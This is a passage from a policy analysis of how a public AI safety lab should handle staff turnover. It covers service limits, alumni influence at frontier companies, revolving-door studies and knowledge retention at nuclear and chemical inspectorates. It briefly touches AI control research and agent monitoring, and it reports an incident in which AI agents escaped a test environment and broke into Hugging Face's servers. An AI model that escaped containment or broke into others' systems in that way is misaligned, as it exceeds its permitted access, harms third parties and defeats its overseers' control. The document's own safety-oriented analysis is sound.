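Paying for posts elsewhere would directly address the shortage of public jobs, but it is expensive because the posts accumulate. If the lab offered a five-year post at a university or nonprofit to each of the 20 people a year who would otherwise join companies, it would eventually be paying for about 100 posts at once. At £150,000 each, that is £15 million a year, or half its payroll. Offering only five posts a year would eventually cost about £3.8 million a year. A government might do better to fund these posts separately and open them to everyone, including researchers who had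 never worked at the lab.

Repayment clauses, which require leavers to refund the cost of their training if they join a company too soon, would recover some money but would hardly change where people go. Someone on £100,000 who gets a 63% rise would earn back a £75,000 repayment in just over a year, and a frontier company could pay it for them. People with modest offers would be the most likely to feel trapped. A clause would also be hard to defend if the person left because they had reached the lab's own service limit, and it could put off good applicants.

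People recruited on leave from companies arrive with much of the training that the lab would otherwise provide, and they are expected to go back. But because they know who will employ them next, the lab would have to keep them away from tests of that company's models and from any tests it wants to keep secret. If most of them came from the two or three companies the lab examines most often, they could do little of its central work.

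## Judging whether former staff carry safety practices into companies

Supporters of deliberate turnover hope that people who leave for frontier companies will make those companies more careful. If they do, part of what the public spends on training them still goes toward safety. But a list of former staff and their new employers can't show whether they have this effect.

### Four conditions for influence

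A former employee spreads the lab's practices only if all of these are true:

1. They learned something at the lab that the company doesn't already do well. To show this, the lab needs to know what they could do when they arrived and when they left.
2. They have a job where it applies. A job title is weak evidence, so the lab needs to know the person's team and duties.
3. They still believe in it after a year or two among colleagues with other priorities. The best evidence is what they have proposed or objected to since joining.
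4. They have enough authority to change what the company does. This requires a specific decision, such as a new test or a delayed release, that documents or colleagues trace back to them.

Convictions can change with the workplace. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving blames "AI lab blinders" for his earlier doubts about independent research.

The chance of influence is the product of the four probabilities, so it can be low even if each condition seems likely. In the earlier example, about 20 people a year left a 200-person lab for frontier companies. Suppose 90% of them had learned a useful practice, half of those got a job where it applied, 70% of those kept their conviction and 20% of those had enough authority. Then 6.3% of the 20, or slightly more than one person a year, would change a company's practices. These percentages are guesses, but they show where the lab could make the most difference.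 Perfect training would raise the total by only a ninth, while doubling the share with authority would double it.

Senior leavers are more likely than junior ones to change a company's safety practices, because a fellow who leaves after three years will usually join at a level where other people decide which tests to run. A single change could still matter a lot if it stopped the release of a dangerous model.

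An evaluation should credit a service limit only with the effects of people who would otherwise have stayed at the lab. In the example, 21 of the 51 people who leave each year do so because they reach a limit, and about eight of those 21 join companies. At the same odds, the limits would lead to one change in company practice every two years.

### What happens when financial firms hire former regulators

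Nobody has measured whether former staff carry safety practices into AI companies, and the closest evidence comes from finance. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied firms that hired former employees of US financial regulators between 2001 and 2015. According to *Exposing the revolving door in executive branch agencies*, their sample contained 994 listed firms, and 31% had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management.

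In the quarter after a firm hired someone from its own regulator, its share price became steadier. Its idiosyncratic volatility, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain, was lower by about 7.5% of the average (a fall from 2% a day to 1.85%, for example). The firms also reduced their debt relative to their size. Firms with former regulators more often employed a chief risk officer and had a board committee devoted to risk. Most of the effects were stronger for hires from agencies that monitor how much risk firms take, such as the Federal Reserve, than for hires from agencies that police markets.

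Shive and Forster then tested whether regulatory experience explained the pattern. They didn't find the same pattern when firms hired executives without such experience, or hired from an agency that didn't regulate them. Some chief executives had gained regulatory experience without being hired for it, because banks had elected them to the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank. Risk did not fall at their firms.

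Shive and Forster conclude that firms hire former regulators when they already see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator has asked them to. The hire would then result from the decision to be careful rather than cause it. The speed of the change supports this reading, since one person could hardly rebuild a bank's risk management in three months. The election test is less convincing because a chief executive who sits part-time on a Federal Reserve board learns much less about supervision than someone who has inspected banks for years.

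Even if the firm decides first, it may need the former regulator's knowledge to carry out its decision. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2015) proposed a "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, in which firms value what people learn at a regulator. The rival explanation is that firms reward officials for lenient treatment, but Shive and Forster found little direct evidence of that in public enforcement records. In *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, Katic (2015) argues that firms may want both expertise and connections.

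These results from finance are hard to apply to AI. Shive and Forster studied senior people, whereas most of a safety lab's leavers would be researchers and engineers. Bank regulators can also punish a firm that ignores them, while the UK AI Security Institute needs developers' consent even to test a model. *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) counts 298 S&P 500 companies that had hired at least one former official for a leadership position, so researchers can compare them with the other 202, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies to compare.

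Studies of other professions give mixed evidence on how well knowledge moves with people. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) used patents to follow engineers who changed employers. The new firm learned more from them when their expertise was far from its own and when they worked outside its main technical areas. Safety testers may meet both conditions at a company whose main skill is building models. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that star analysts at investment banks performed worse after changing firms, and that their performance stayed lower for at least five years. Analysts who moved with teammates had no significant decline. A tester who joins a company alone may therefore achieve less than they did at the lab. A whole team would achieve more, but losing it would do the lab much more harm.

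### Documented cases in AI

Safety cases, the structured safety arguments that Irving's team worked on at the UK institute, are the practice that former staff are most likely to have carried into a company. According to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*, Korbak worked on safety cases and AI control at the institute before joining OpenAI to monitor AI agents for misaligned behaviour. Jasmine Wang, a former OpenAI intern, led a team at the institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025 and co-leading its safety cases programme. These details about Wang come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026.

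On 28 September 2026, days before news of the dismissals broke, the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), sets out the procedure:

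- The training team explains how it will prevent misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time.

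This procedure is a substantial change if OpenAI follows it. A former institute employee helped to run the programme it belongs to, but OpenAI could have adopted the procedure without her. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had publicly set out the idea two years earlier, and other industries have used safety cases for much longer. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to act. In July 2026 it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter does not specify who proposed the programme, what Wang's team at the institute did or how much of the guidelines she wrote.

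AI control is another possible case. According to Irving, no developer had control defences in place when the institute began its research, so the researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check what their agents have done. Korbak moved from control research at the institute to monitoring at OpenAI, and MATS lists Ollie Matthews as having moved from the institute's control team to OpenAI's alignment team. This sequence fits equally well with former staff bringing methods with them or with companies reading the institute's papers, and Irving does not credit anyone who moved.

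Paul Christiano, who has been head of safety at the US institute, has the clearest authority. The OpenAI Foundation committee he joined in September 2026 has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* ("OpenAI adds a well-known AI campaigner to its board") (Сизов, 2026). However, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before he worked for the government, so what he does at OpenAI now can't all be credited to the institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wants outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, it is too early to count his appointment as influence.

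| Person | Work at a public institute | Post at a company | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine Wang | Led a team in the UK | Co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme | Helped run a programme, but her part in the published guidelines is unclear |
| Tomek Korbak | Safety cases and AI control in the UK | Monitored agents at OpenAI and co-wrote its safety strategy | Contributed to strategy, but no known link to a method from the institute |
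| Paul Christiano | Head of safety in the US | OpenAI Foundation board and safety committee | Formal authority, no known change yet |
| Ollie Matthews | Control team in the UK | OpenAI's alignment team | Employment only |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director in the US | Anthropic | Employment only |

Companies can also learn from an institute without hiring its staff. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off some defences so that the institute's testers could examine others separately. The testers, who were specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity, looked for weaknesses that OpenAI could then fix. This testing depends on the institute having experienced staff. When one of them joins OpenAI, the institute has one fewer person who can test the models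 of OpenAI and its competitors.

### The 2026 dismissals and resignations

Former institute staff can lose their influence suddenly. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Wang had worked at the UK institute, while Balesni had come from Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation.

OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had broken its rules and "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sinkewicz (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). A week later, after the open letter appeared, OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety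 concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three describe different circumstances. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case did not involve an outside group. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been using that access for recruitment, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

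OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute over its firing of safety team members. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Staff at public institutes normally talk openly to outside evaluators, and this may be one of the habits the public would most like former staff to keep. It is also the habit most likely to conflict with a company's secrecy rules. But this doesn't show that government experience caused the dismissals, since Balesni had none and Wang's alleged offence was of another kind.

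Some of what the three wanted has continued since their dismissal. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November, the company announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would assess its systems from inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

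Other researchers have left because they disagreed with their employers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). His resignation is evidence about the limits on company researchers in general, not about people from public institutes. A resignation also draws attention to the arguments a researcher lost, and any they won may never become public.

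A reorganisation can remove a person's authority even if they keep their job. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, the third safety group it had dismantled. In July it had moved safety work back into its research division, and its head of safety left at the same time. Such a move could bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, or leave them with less power to object. A lab that tracks its former staff should ask who can overrule them now, and ask again after each reorganisation.

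### Whether company safety work is too narrow

If safety work at companies is as narrow as Irving thinks, even influential former staff may spread only the practices that companies already like. He doubts that the companies' current strategies will be enough, and thinks independent organisations could supply the missing ones. He also thinks no single approach to alignment is very likely to work, which makes variety more valuable.

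The best reply starts from Irving's concession that some experiments are easiest inside a company, such as those that need full-scale training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models. If the most serious dangers appear first during large training runs, researchers who can watch those runs may learn more than outsiders with a wider choice of methods. People inside a company can also put a finding into practice quickly. Christiano points out that developers have a lot of power to improve matters on their own, including by slowing down. The range of company work can also widen. For example, companies adopted the control monitors that Irving welcomes, a kind of defence that the institute's researchers could previously study only in simulation.

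That example suggests that outside labs and companies need each other. An outside lab can develop a method before any company wants it, and someone inside a company can then help apply it. A service limit could supply companies with such people, but it would hurt the labs if staff had to leave before they had finished developing a method worth taking with them.

### What a lab should record about its alumni

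A lab could start collecting better evidence with its first recruits. When someone joins, the lab should record their previous employers and the methods they already know. Otherwise it might take credit for skills that Wang or Christiano had learned at OpenAI years before.

When someone leaves for a company, the lab should record their new team, their duties, who they report to and which practices they hope to introduce. Recording these hopes in advance makes it harder to pick out a success later and claim it was planned. After one, two and five years, the lab can ask what they proposed and what the company did about it. Rejected proposals matter as much as accepted ones, because they show whether former staff lack the conviction to propose changes or the authority to get them adopted.

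Former staff may overestimate their importance, so each change they report needs a second source, such as a company document or a colleague who never worked at the lab. The lab could then sort its alumni into four groups: those who only work at a company, those who work on a relevant practice, those who report having changed it, and those whose account a second source has confirmed. Only the last group would count as having documented influence. People who don't reply should stay in the total as unknowns.

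The lab also needs to know what would have happened without its former staff. It could keep a list of when each frontier company adopted practices such as safety cases, outside testing and agent monitoring, alongside the dates of relevant hires, incidents, publications and new laws. If a company announced a practice before the former employee arrived, the hire can't have caused the announcement, though the person may have helped carry out the practice. The lab could also compare its alumni with people in similar company jobs who came from universities or nonprofits, much as Shive and Forster compared former regulators with other executives. If both groups introduce new tests equally often, experience at the lab probably adds little.

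These questions could get people into trouble, as the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR shows. The lab should ask only about matters the company has made public or has allowed the person to discuss. It could seek a standing agreement with each company about what former staff may report, preferably as part of the agreement that gives the lab access to models.

With 20 people a year joining companies, the lab would have about 100 cases after five years. That is enough to distinguish frequent influence from almost none, but not to measure small differences between companies. Before it sees the results, the lab should decide how many confirmed changes would justify losing those staff. If it finds fewer, it should stop using the spread of safety practice as a reason for a service limit.

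## Keeping knowledge when staff must leave

The best evidence on how well organisations prepare for planned departures comes from the bodies that inspect chemical and nuclear sites. These bodies do technical inspections for governments, as a safety lab does, and many of their staff have to leave after about seven years.

### What a lab loses when a tester leaves

Some knowledge is on record, but nobody can find it. Suppose a company's engineer promised in an email that the lab would get the next model two weeks before its release. If the email is in a former employee's inbox, the lab can't hold the company to the promise. The reasons for old decisions get lost in the same way. A tester may have dropped some questions from a chemistry test because the answers had leaked onto the internet. A successor who doesn't know this may put the questions back, and the next model will look more dangerous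 than it is.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that the person who has it never wrote it down and perhaps couldn't. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, reports that none of the laboratories he studied managed to copy a new kind of laser from written sources alone. Experienced testers of AI models have a similar skill. When they read the record of a test, they may sense that a model failed because the testing software broke, not because the model lacked the ability. Such faults are common. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 programmers to check part of SWE-bench, a popular coding test, and they flagged 61% of the tasks because the automatic marking might reject correct answers.

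Experienced staff also know whom to ask. A long-serving tester knows which engineer at a company can restore lost access on a Friday night, and which biologist had doubts about last year's danger threshold. A contact list preserves the names but not the trust that makes people answer. It also goes out of date quickly, because company staff change jobs too.

Better filing would recover the email, but a newcomer can learn to spot artefacts only by working alongside someone who already can.

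### How US weapons laboratories relearned Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1989, and a decade later the government needed more of it to refurbish the W76 warhead. A 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Solving the production problems cost $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

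Recovering the old process wasn't enough. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), the modern plant purified one ingredient more thoroughly than the old plant had, which removed an essential impurity. The original engineers hadn't known that the impurity mattered and had set only an upper limit for it.

Exit interviews can't recover facts that nobody knew, but a lab can guard against losing them by keeping its original materials as well as the explanations. For a test of an AI model, that means keeping the exact prompts, software versions and raw outputs, because the score may depend on a formatting detail that its designers never noticed.

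Fogbank is an extreme case. Production had stopped for more than ten years, and the experts had retired or left for ordinary reasons, not because of a service limit. A lab that runs a test every month would notice missing knowledge much sooner, so the risk is greater for tests it rarely needs.

### Seven years at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with the treaty banning these weapons. In 1999, its member states adopted a seven-year limit on staff service. They want it to remain a "non-career organisation" and to recruit from as many countries as possible, which is easier if posts regularly become vacant.

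The limit took effect in stages. OPCW (2003) set average turnover at one-seventh of the staff a year, or 14%. A seven-year limit produces that rate only if nobody resigns. At the 15% resignation rate in the earlier examples, 23% of staff would leave each year. The director-general could keep some people beyond seven years to protect the organisation's finances and operations, but all of them had to leave by the end of 2009.

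Member states have since made three exceptions:

- In 2014 they let the director-general rehire former inspectors. They have renewed this "exceptional and interim measure" four times, most recently in OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). An inspector can return for up to three years after a break, if no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired people may fill at most 20% of inspector posts.
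- OPCW (2023) introduced one-year extensions, for up to three years beyond the limit and in no more than 10 posts at a time. Candidates need excellent evaluations, including for how well they share and record knowledge.
- OPCW (2025) let former staff compete for selected posts and serve a second seven-year term, normally after at least three years away. This applies to at most 20 posts, and nobody can do it twice.

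Someone could therefore now work at the OPCW for at least 14 years in two spells. Member states have kept the principle of limited tenure, but they have repeatedly had to make exceptions for experienced people.

In 2023 the OPCW's seven-year limit on service removed 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders. The pandemic had already given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain experience. The director-general told member states in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that the limit made it difficult to keep the right mix of technical specialities and affected training, succession planning and readiness for emergencies. The director-general added that rehiring had made "a noticeable positive impact".

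These are a manager's judgments, not measurements, and the director-general had an interest in having more freedom over staffing. The same update gives no example of an inspection that failed because of the limit. But member states, which had originally wanted the limit, found the problem serious enough to change their rule.

The OPCW also has to preserve the skills for challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to a site that another country suspects. No country has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, so inspectors have to learn through practice exercises instead of on the job. In May 2025, 13 of them rehearsed complex scenarios in Slovakia with live chemical agents, including how to take samples and document who had handled them. A safety lab would need similar rehearsals for emergencies, such as testing a model within a day because it has escaped its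 developer's control.

### Exemptions at the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. According to a review by the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which oversees organisations across the UN system, professional staff normally serve for five years and at most seven. The director-general can then grant a long-term appointment, renewable every five years until retirement. An informal guideline caps these appointments at 40% of professional staff.

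The review gives largely the same reasons for rotation as EMBL, but adds that it lets the agency appoint people from more countries and deal with poor performance. In interviews, most member states' representatives favoured keeping the policy, while most of the staff who answered a survey opposed it or wanted it reformed.

Many of the exemptions went to the department that does the inspections. In 2011, 54% of its 419 professional staff had long-term appointments, compared with 18% in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation. *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), a report by VCDNP, a Vienna think tank on nuclear weapons policy, explains that the agency originally exempted all inspectors because they were expensive to recruit and train and it valued their long memory. It began applying the seven-year limit to them only around 2010.

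The agency adopted the stricter policy because of a legal problem. In the 1990s, staff whose contracts had ended appealed to the ILO tribunal, which found in several cases that repeated extensions had created an expectation of another one after about seven years. The agency therefore had a reason to stop at seven years that was unrelated to how long an inspector takes to become good at the job.

VCDNP argues that a single limit is a poor fit for inspectors and for the analysts who study environmental samples or track quantities of nuclear material, because they take years to become competent. It also warns that rotation can weaken inspectors' independence from their own governments. But permanent staff may "retire in place" and block promotions. VCDNP suggests moving people between jobs inside the agency or giving them sabbaticals. It also considers performance-based extensions, but these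 work only if managers record poor performance, and by most accounts IAEA managers seldom do.

Goldschmidt (2010), who had run the inspections department, was more worried about recruitment. He warned of a coming staffing crisis, particularly in specialities that private employers also want, and called for changes to pay and the rotation policy.

Few people left because of the limit. In 2011, 9% of professional staff left, including 5.1% who retired, 2.1% whose contracts expired and 1.5% who resigned. Although turnover was low, the Joint Inspection Unit heard that some key people had left without passing on essential information to their colleagues. In some cases this badly disrupted work and harmed the agency's reputation with its partners.

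The IAEA calculated that hiring two people for seven years each, instead of one for 14, saves a net €76,000, because it adds €74,000 to some costs and cuts €150,000 from others. CERN's staff association counted the years in which people do useful work and reached the opposite conclusion. The IAEA's €74,000 can include little for a newcomer's months of slower work, let alone for lost expertise.

IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that 249 professional staff left in the two years to June 2025 and only 175 joined, partly because a tight budget delayed recruitment. That left 199 of 1,335 posts empty, with no one in them to take over the work. Over the next seven years, the agency expects 277 people to retire, more than three times the 83 it expects to leave at the end of their final fixed-term contracts. Many of the retirees will also have been there much longer. A lab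 that makes some posts permanent will still need handovers when those staff retire.

### When set procedures soften the harm

Few organisations have estimated what turnover costs them. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that high turnover cost the UK civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is small compared with a pay bill of many billions, but it excludes the delays and mistakes that follow when someone leaves a project halfway through. Many of those who left had only moved to another government job, often because that was the surest way to get a pay rise. Their old teams lost people who understood the work, but the teams could still phone them.

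In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) analysed 48 months of records from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores where managers let staff deviate from the company's standard procedures, but higher turnover had no negative effect where managers enforced them.

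This is a correlation, and managers who enforce procedures may be better in other ways. Ton and Huckman also limit their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Running an established test on each new model is work of this kind, so a lab with strict procedures could probably give it to people on short contracts. Deciding whether a surprising result is real is much less routine. Strict procedures can also preserve mistakes, as in James March's simulation. A lab should therefore record the reason for each step, so that a newcomer can tell when it no longer applies.

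### A procedure for keeping knowledge

The steps below follow an employee's time at the lab, from the first contract to the years after they leave.

1. **Stagger the end dates.** Before signing a contract, the manager should check when the rest of the team is due to leave. The loss of 21 team leaders in one year at the OPCW shows why. The UK AI Security Institute faces a similar problem around 2027, when 15 of its best-paid appointments end. A simple rule would be that no more than a third of a team's senior people may reach their end dates in the same year.

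2. **Keep a permanent core.** The test for permanent posts identifies which jobs belong in it. The IAEA's exemptions for inspectors support this step, as do the OPCW's repeated exceptions. But permanent staff can leave together too. American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026) reports that the US government office that cleans up old nuclear sites lost 409 people in 2025, most of whom accepted an offer to resign that the government made to staff across many agencies. It has 856 left. According to Weapons Complex Monitor, auditors found that new recruits at one of its sites, Hanford, had trouble making up for the lost knowledge. Each person in the core therefore needs a deputy who can do the essential parts of the job.

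3. **Log decisions as people make them.** An entry needs only the decision, the reason, the alternatives, the names of those involved and what would justify changing it. The lab should log company promises in the same place, with a link to the original message. When a result turns out to be an artefact, someone should mark the result itself, because a reader may never see a correction in a separate file.

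4. **Make evaluations reproducible.** The lab should store the code, prompts, software versions, raw outputs and scoring rules together. Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software, already saves much of this in a log for each test. Running a test again also requires the same model, which its developer may have withdrawn, so the lab should ask for continued access or at least keep every output. Every few months a newcomer should try to repeat an old evaluation from the records alone, while its authors are still there to fill the gaps.

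5. **Arrange an overlap.** In 2011 the IAEA took an average of 15 weeks to draft a vacancy notice and another 23 to approve an appointment, and the person chosen might then have to give notice elsewhere. At that pace, a lab has to start recruiting about a year before the end date. The successor should do real tests with the leaver watching, and the leaver should introduce them to company contacts in person. Most leavers in the 200-person example resign, usually with too little notice for any overlap, so the lab can't rely on this step alone.

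6. **Interview leavers while they can still help.** Konecni, Carrillo de Fischer and Martinez, in *Knowledge Management in the Department of Safeguards*, describe the method that the IAEA's inspections department uses for planned departures. Staff who specialise in this work first identify the knowledge that is most at risk. They then choose who should receive it and how, pass it on through briefings, training, stories or documents, and finally check whether the method worked. The interviewer should ask about specific situations, such as what the leaver would check first if a test gave an unexpectedly low score. An interview several months before the end date leaves time for follow-up questions.

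7. **Recall former staff as advisers.** The OPCW's experience of rehiring supports this. It also expects returning staff to teach. An inspector vacancy on the jobs site Impactpool includes training new inspectors, passing on earlier experience of the OPCW and recording the lessons of each mission. Some former staff may welcome the work. When Brookhaven National Laboratory interviewed people who had returned to the United States from the IAEA, several were irritated that their new jobs made little use of what they had learned there. A safety lab has fewer people to recall, because someone who now works for a frontier company can't advise on a competitor's model, and confidentiality duties may limit the rest.

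The table estimates the annual cost of these steps for the 200-person lab. It assumes that each employee costs £150,000 and works 220 days a year. The time allowances are guesses, which a lab should replace with figures from its own records.

| Step | Time needed | Yearly cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered end dates | Very little | Close to zero, though some contracts will be shorter or longer than managers want | Several senior people in one team leave within months |
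| Permanent core | None beyond the normal work | Any extra pay for scarce skills, and fewer openings for newcomers | Only one person can explain an important system |
| Decision log | Half an hour a week for everyone | £375,000 | Colleagues give different reasons for the same threshold |
| Reproducible evaluations | Three extra days for each of 50 evaluations | £100,000 | A newcomer can't repeat an old result |
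| Overlap | Three months for each of 5 long-serving staff and one month for each of 16 fellows | £390,000 | Successors start after the leaver has gone |
| Exit interviews | Three days for each of 51 leavers | £100,000 | Nobody opens the notes again |
| Recall of advisers | Ten people for five days each, at £1,000 a day | £50,000 | Staff phone former colleagues informally to ask where things are |

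The total is about £1 million, or a little over 3% of the payroll. The spending would pay for itself if it saved each of the 51 newcomers about seven weeks of learning time, roughly a quarter of the six months in the example. That would be hard to achieve in a well-documented routine job, but probably not in one where newcomers now have to work out for themselves why earlier tests look the way they do. If money is short, the decision log and reproducible evaluations should come first, because they also preserve what people know when they resign without warning.

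Staff who will soon need another job may neglect records, just as Janelia's scientists were reluctant to spend time on shared work. The OPCW grants extensions only to people who are good at sharing knowledge, which is a sensible answer to this problem. A safety lab could use the same criterion when it awards extensions and permanent posts.

### How far AI assistants can help

An AI assistant that searches the lab's files could find a forgotten email in seconds. It may also be able to spread some tacit skill. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. An assistant trained on the company's past conversations suggested replies while the agents worked. Agents who had it solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and inexperienced agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did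 as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

The company had a huge number of similar conversations to train on and could see which had gone well. A safety lab may run only a few dozen major evaluations a year, on models that keep changing, and might not learn for years whether a judgment was right. An assistant is therefore likely to help newcomers more with running standard tests than with judging a strange result.

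Finding the right record can be hard. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey and colleagues (2025) built the records of a simulated software company, including documents, meeting transcripts, chat messages and code changes. They then asked AI systems questions whose answers were scattered across those records. The best system scored about 33 out of 100, mainly because it failed to find all the relevant evidence. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably do much better now. But a model can't find a reason that nobody recorded, and it may make up a plausible one instead.

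AI assistants may help most by making records quicker to create. They can transcribe meetings, draft log entries for a tester to correct, and prompt anyone who changes a scoring rule to explain why. In a UK government trial with 20,000 civil servants, published in 2025, users of Microsoft's Copilot estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated its own use of Copilot, found no firm evidence that such savings made staff more productive. Still, even a quarter of the estimated saving would cover the half hour a week that the decision log needs.

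A further difficulty for a safety lab is that the best assistants run on models from the companies it examines. Its records contain the weaknesses of unreleased models, details of its tests and candid notes about each developer. The lab could run an open-weight model on its own secure computers, though the best open-weight models are some months behind the closed ones. The assistant would also have to enforce the lab's internal access restrictions, so that a fellow could not use it to read the biological weapons files.

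Exit interviews are a good way to test such an assistant. The interviewer can save twenty questions that the leaver answered well and keep both the questions and the answers out of the files the assistant searches. If the assistant can't answer most of them from the remaining records and point to the right source, the lab knows what to write down before the leaver's last day.

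## Limiting what departing staff may do and disclose

When a tester leaves a public AI safety lab for a frontier company, they may disclose secrets, such as the questions in a hidden test or a way around a model's safeguards. The new employer may gain from what the tester saw in a competitor's unreleased model, even if the tester shares no documents. The tester may also have gone easy on the company while at the lab, hoping for a job there.

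A rule against one kind of conduct by departing staff may do nothing about others. A confidentiality clause can't correct a lenient report that someone wrote the year before leaving, and a ban on lobbying doesn't stop an engineer from using their knowledge of which of a rival's methods worked.

### Evidence that officials favour future employers

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide which inventions get a patent. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million decisions made between 2001 and 2015 with the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random among the specialists in each narrow field, so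 examiners could not pick a favoured firm's easiest cases.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, depending on how the comparison adjusted for other differences between examiners and firms. The gap in approval rates was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, and the average approval rate was 63%.

Three further results make it less likely that the examiners simply admired those firms' work. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in their eventual employer's postcode, where they might have taken a job instead. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and about seven in weak years. Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

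Regulatory capture can happen without a corrupt deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials and firms can learn what to expect from past behaviour and industry norms. Investigators enforcing ordinary anti-corruption rules then have no agreement to uncover.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Patents granted by the examiners who later joined law firms received 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, so these examiners may have been better at the job except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite studies of bank examiners, which tended not to find favouritism, and a study that found law firms hired the harsher prosecutors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context*, researchers'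 conclusions vary with the agency they study.

AI testers may resemble the prosecutors more than the patent examiners. A company's safety team might well want to hire someone who found a serious flaw in its model. But every frontier company is a possible employer, so testers could become slightly too lenient towards all of them, which a comparison between companies would not reveal. The lab's best protection is to have two people score important results separately. Patent examiners mostly decide alone, and their supervisors tend to approve the decisions with little checking.

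Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think their results alone justify restricting where officials can work after they leave. Restrictions could put off talented recruits, and the prospect of a good later job may make officials work harder.

### What each restriction can do

| Restriction | What it stops | How the lab enforces it | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong confidentiality | Disclosure of tests, model weaknesses and company secrets | Court action, if it can prove a leak | Low, since companies ask for the same |
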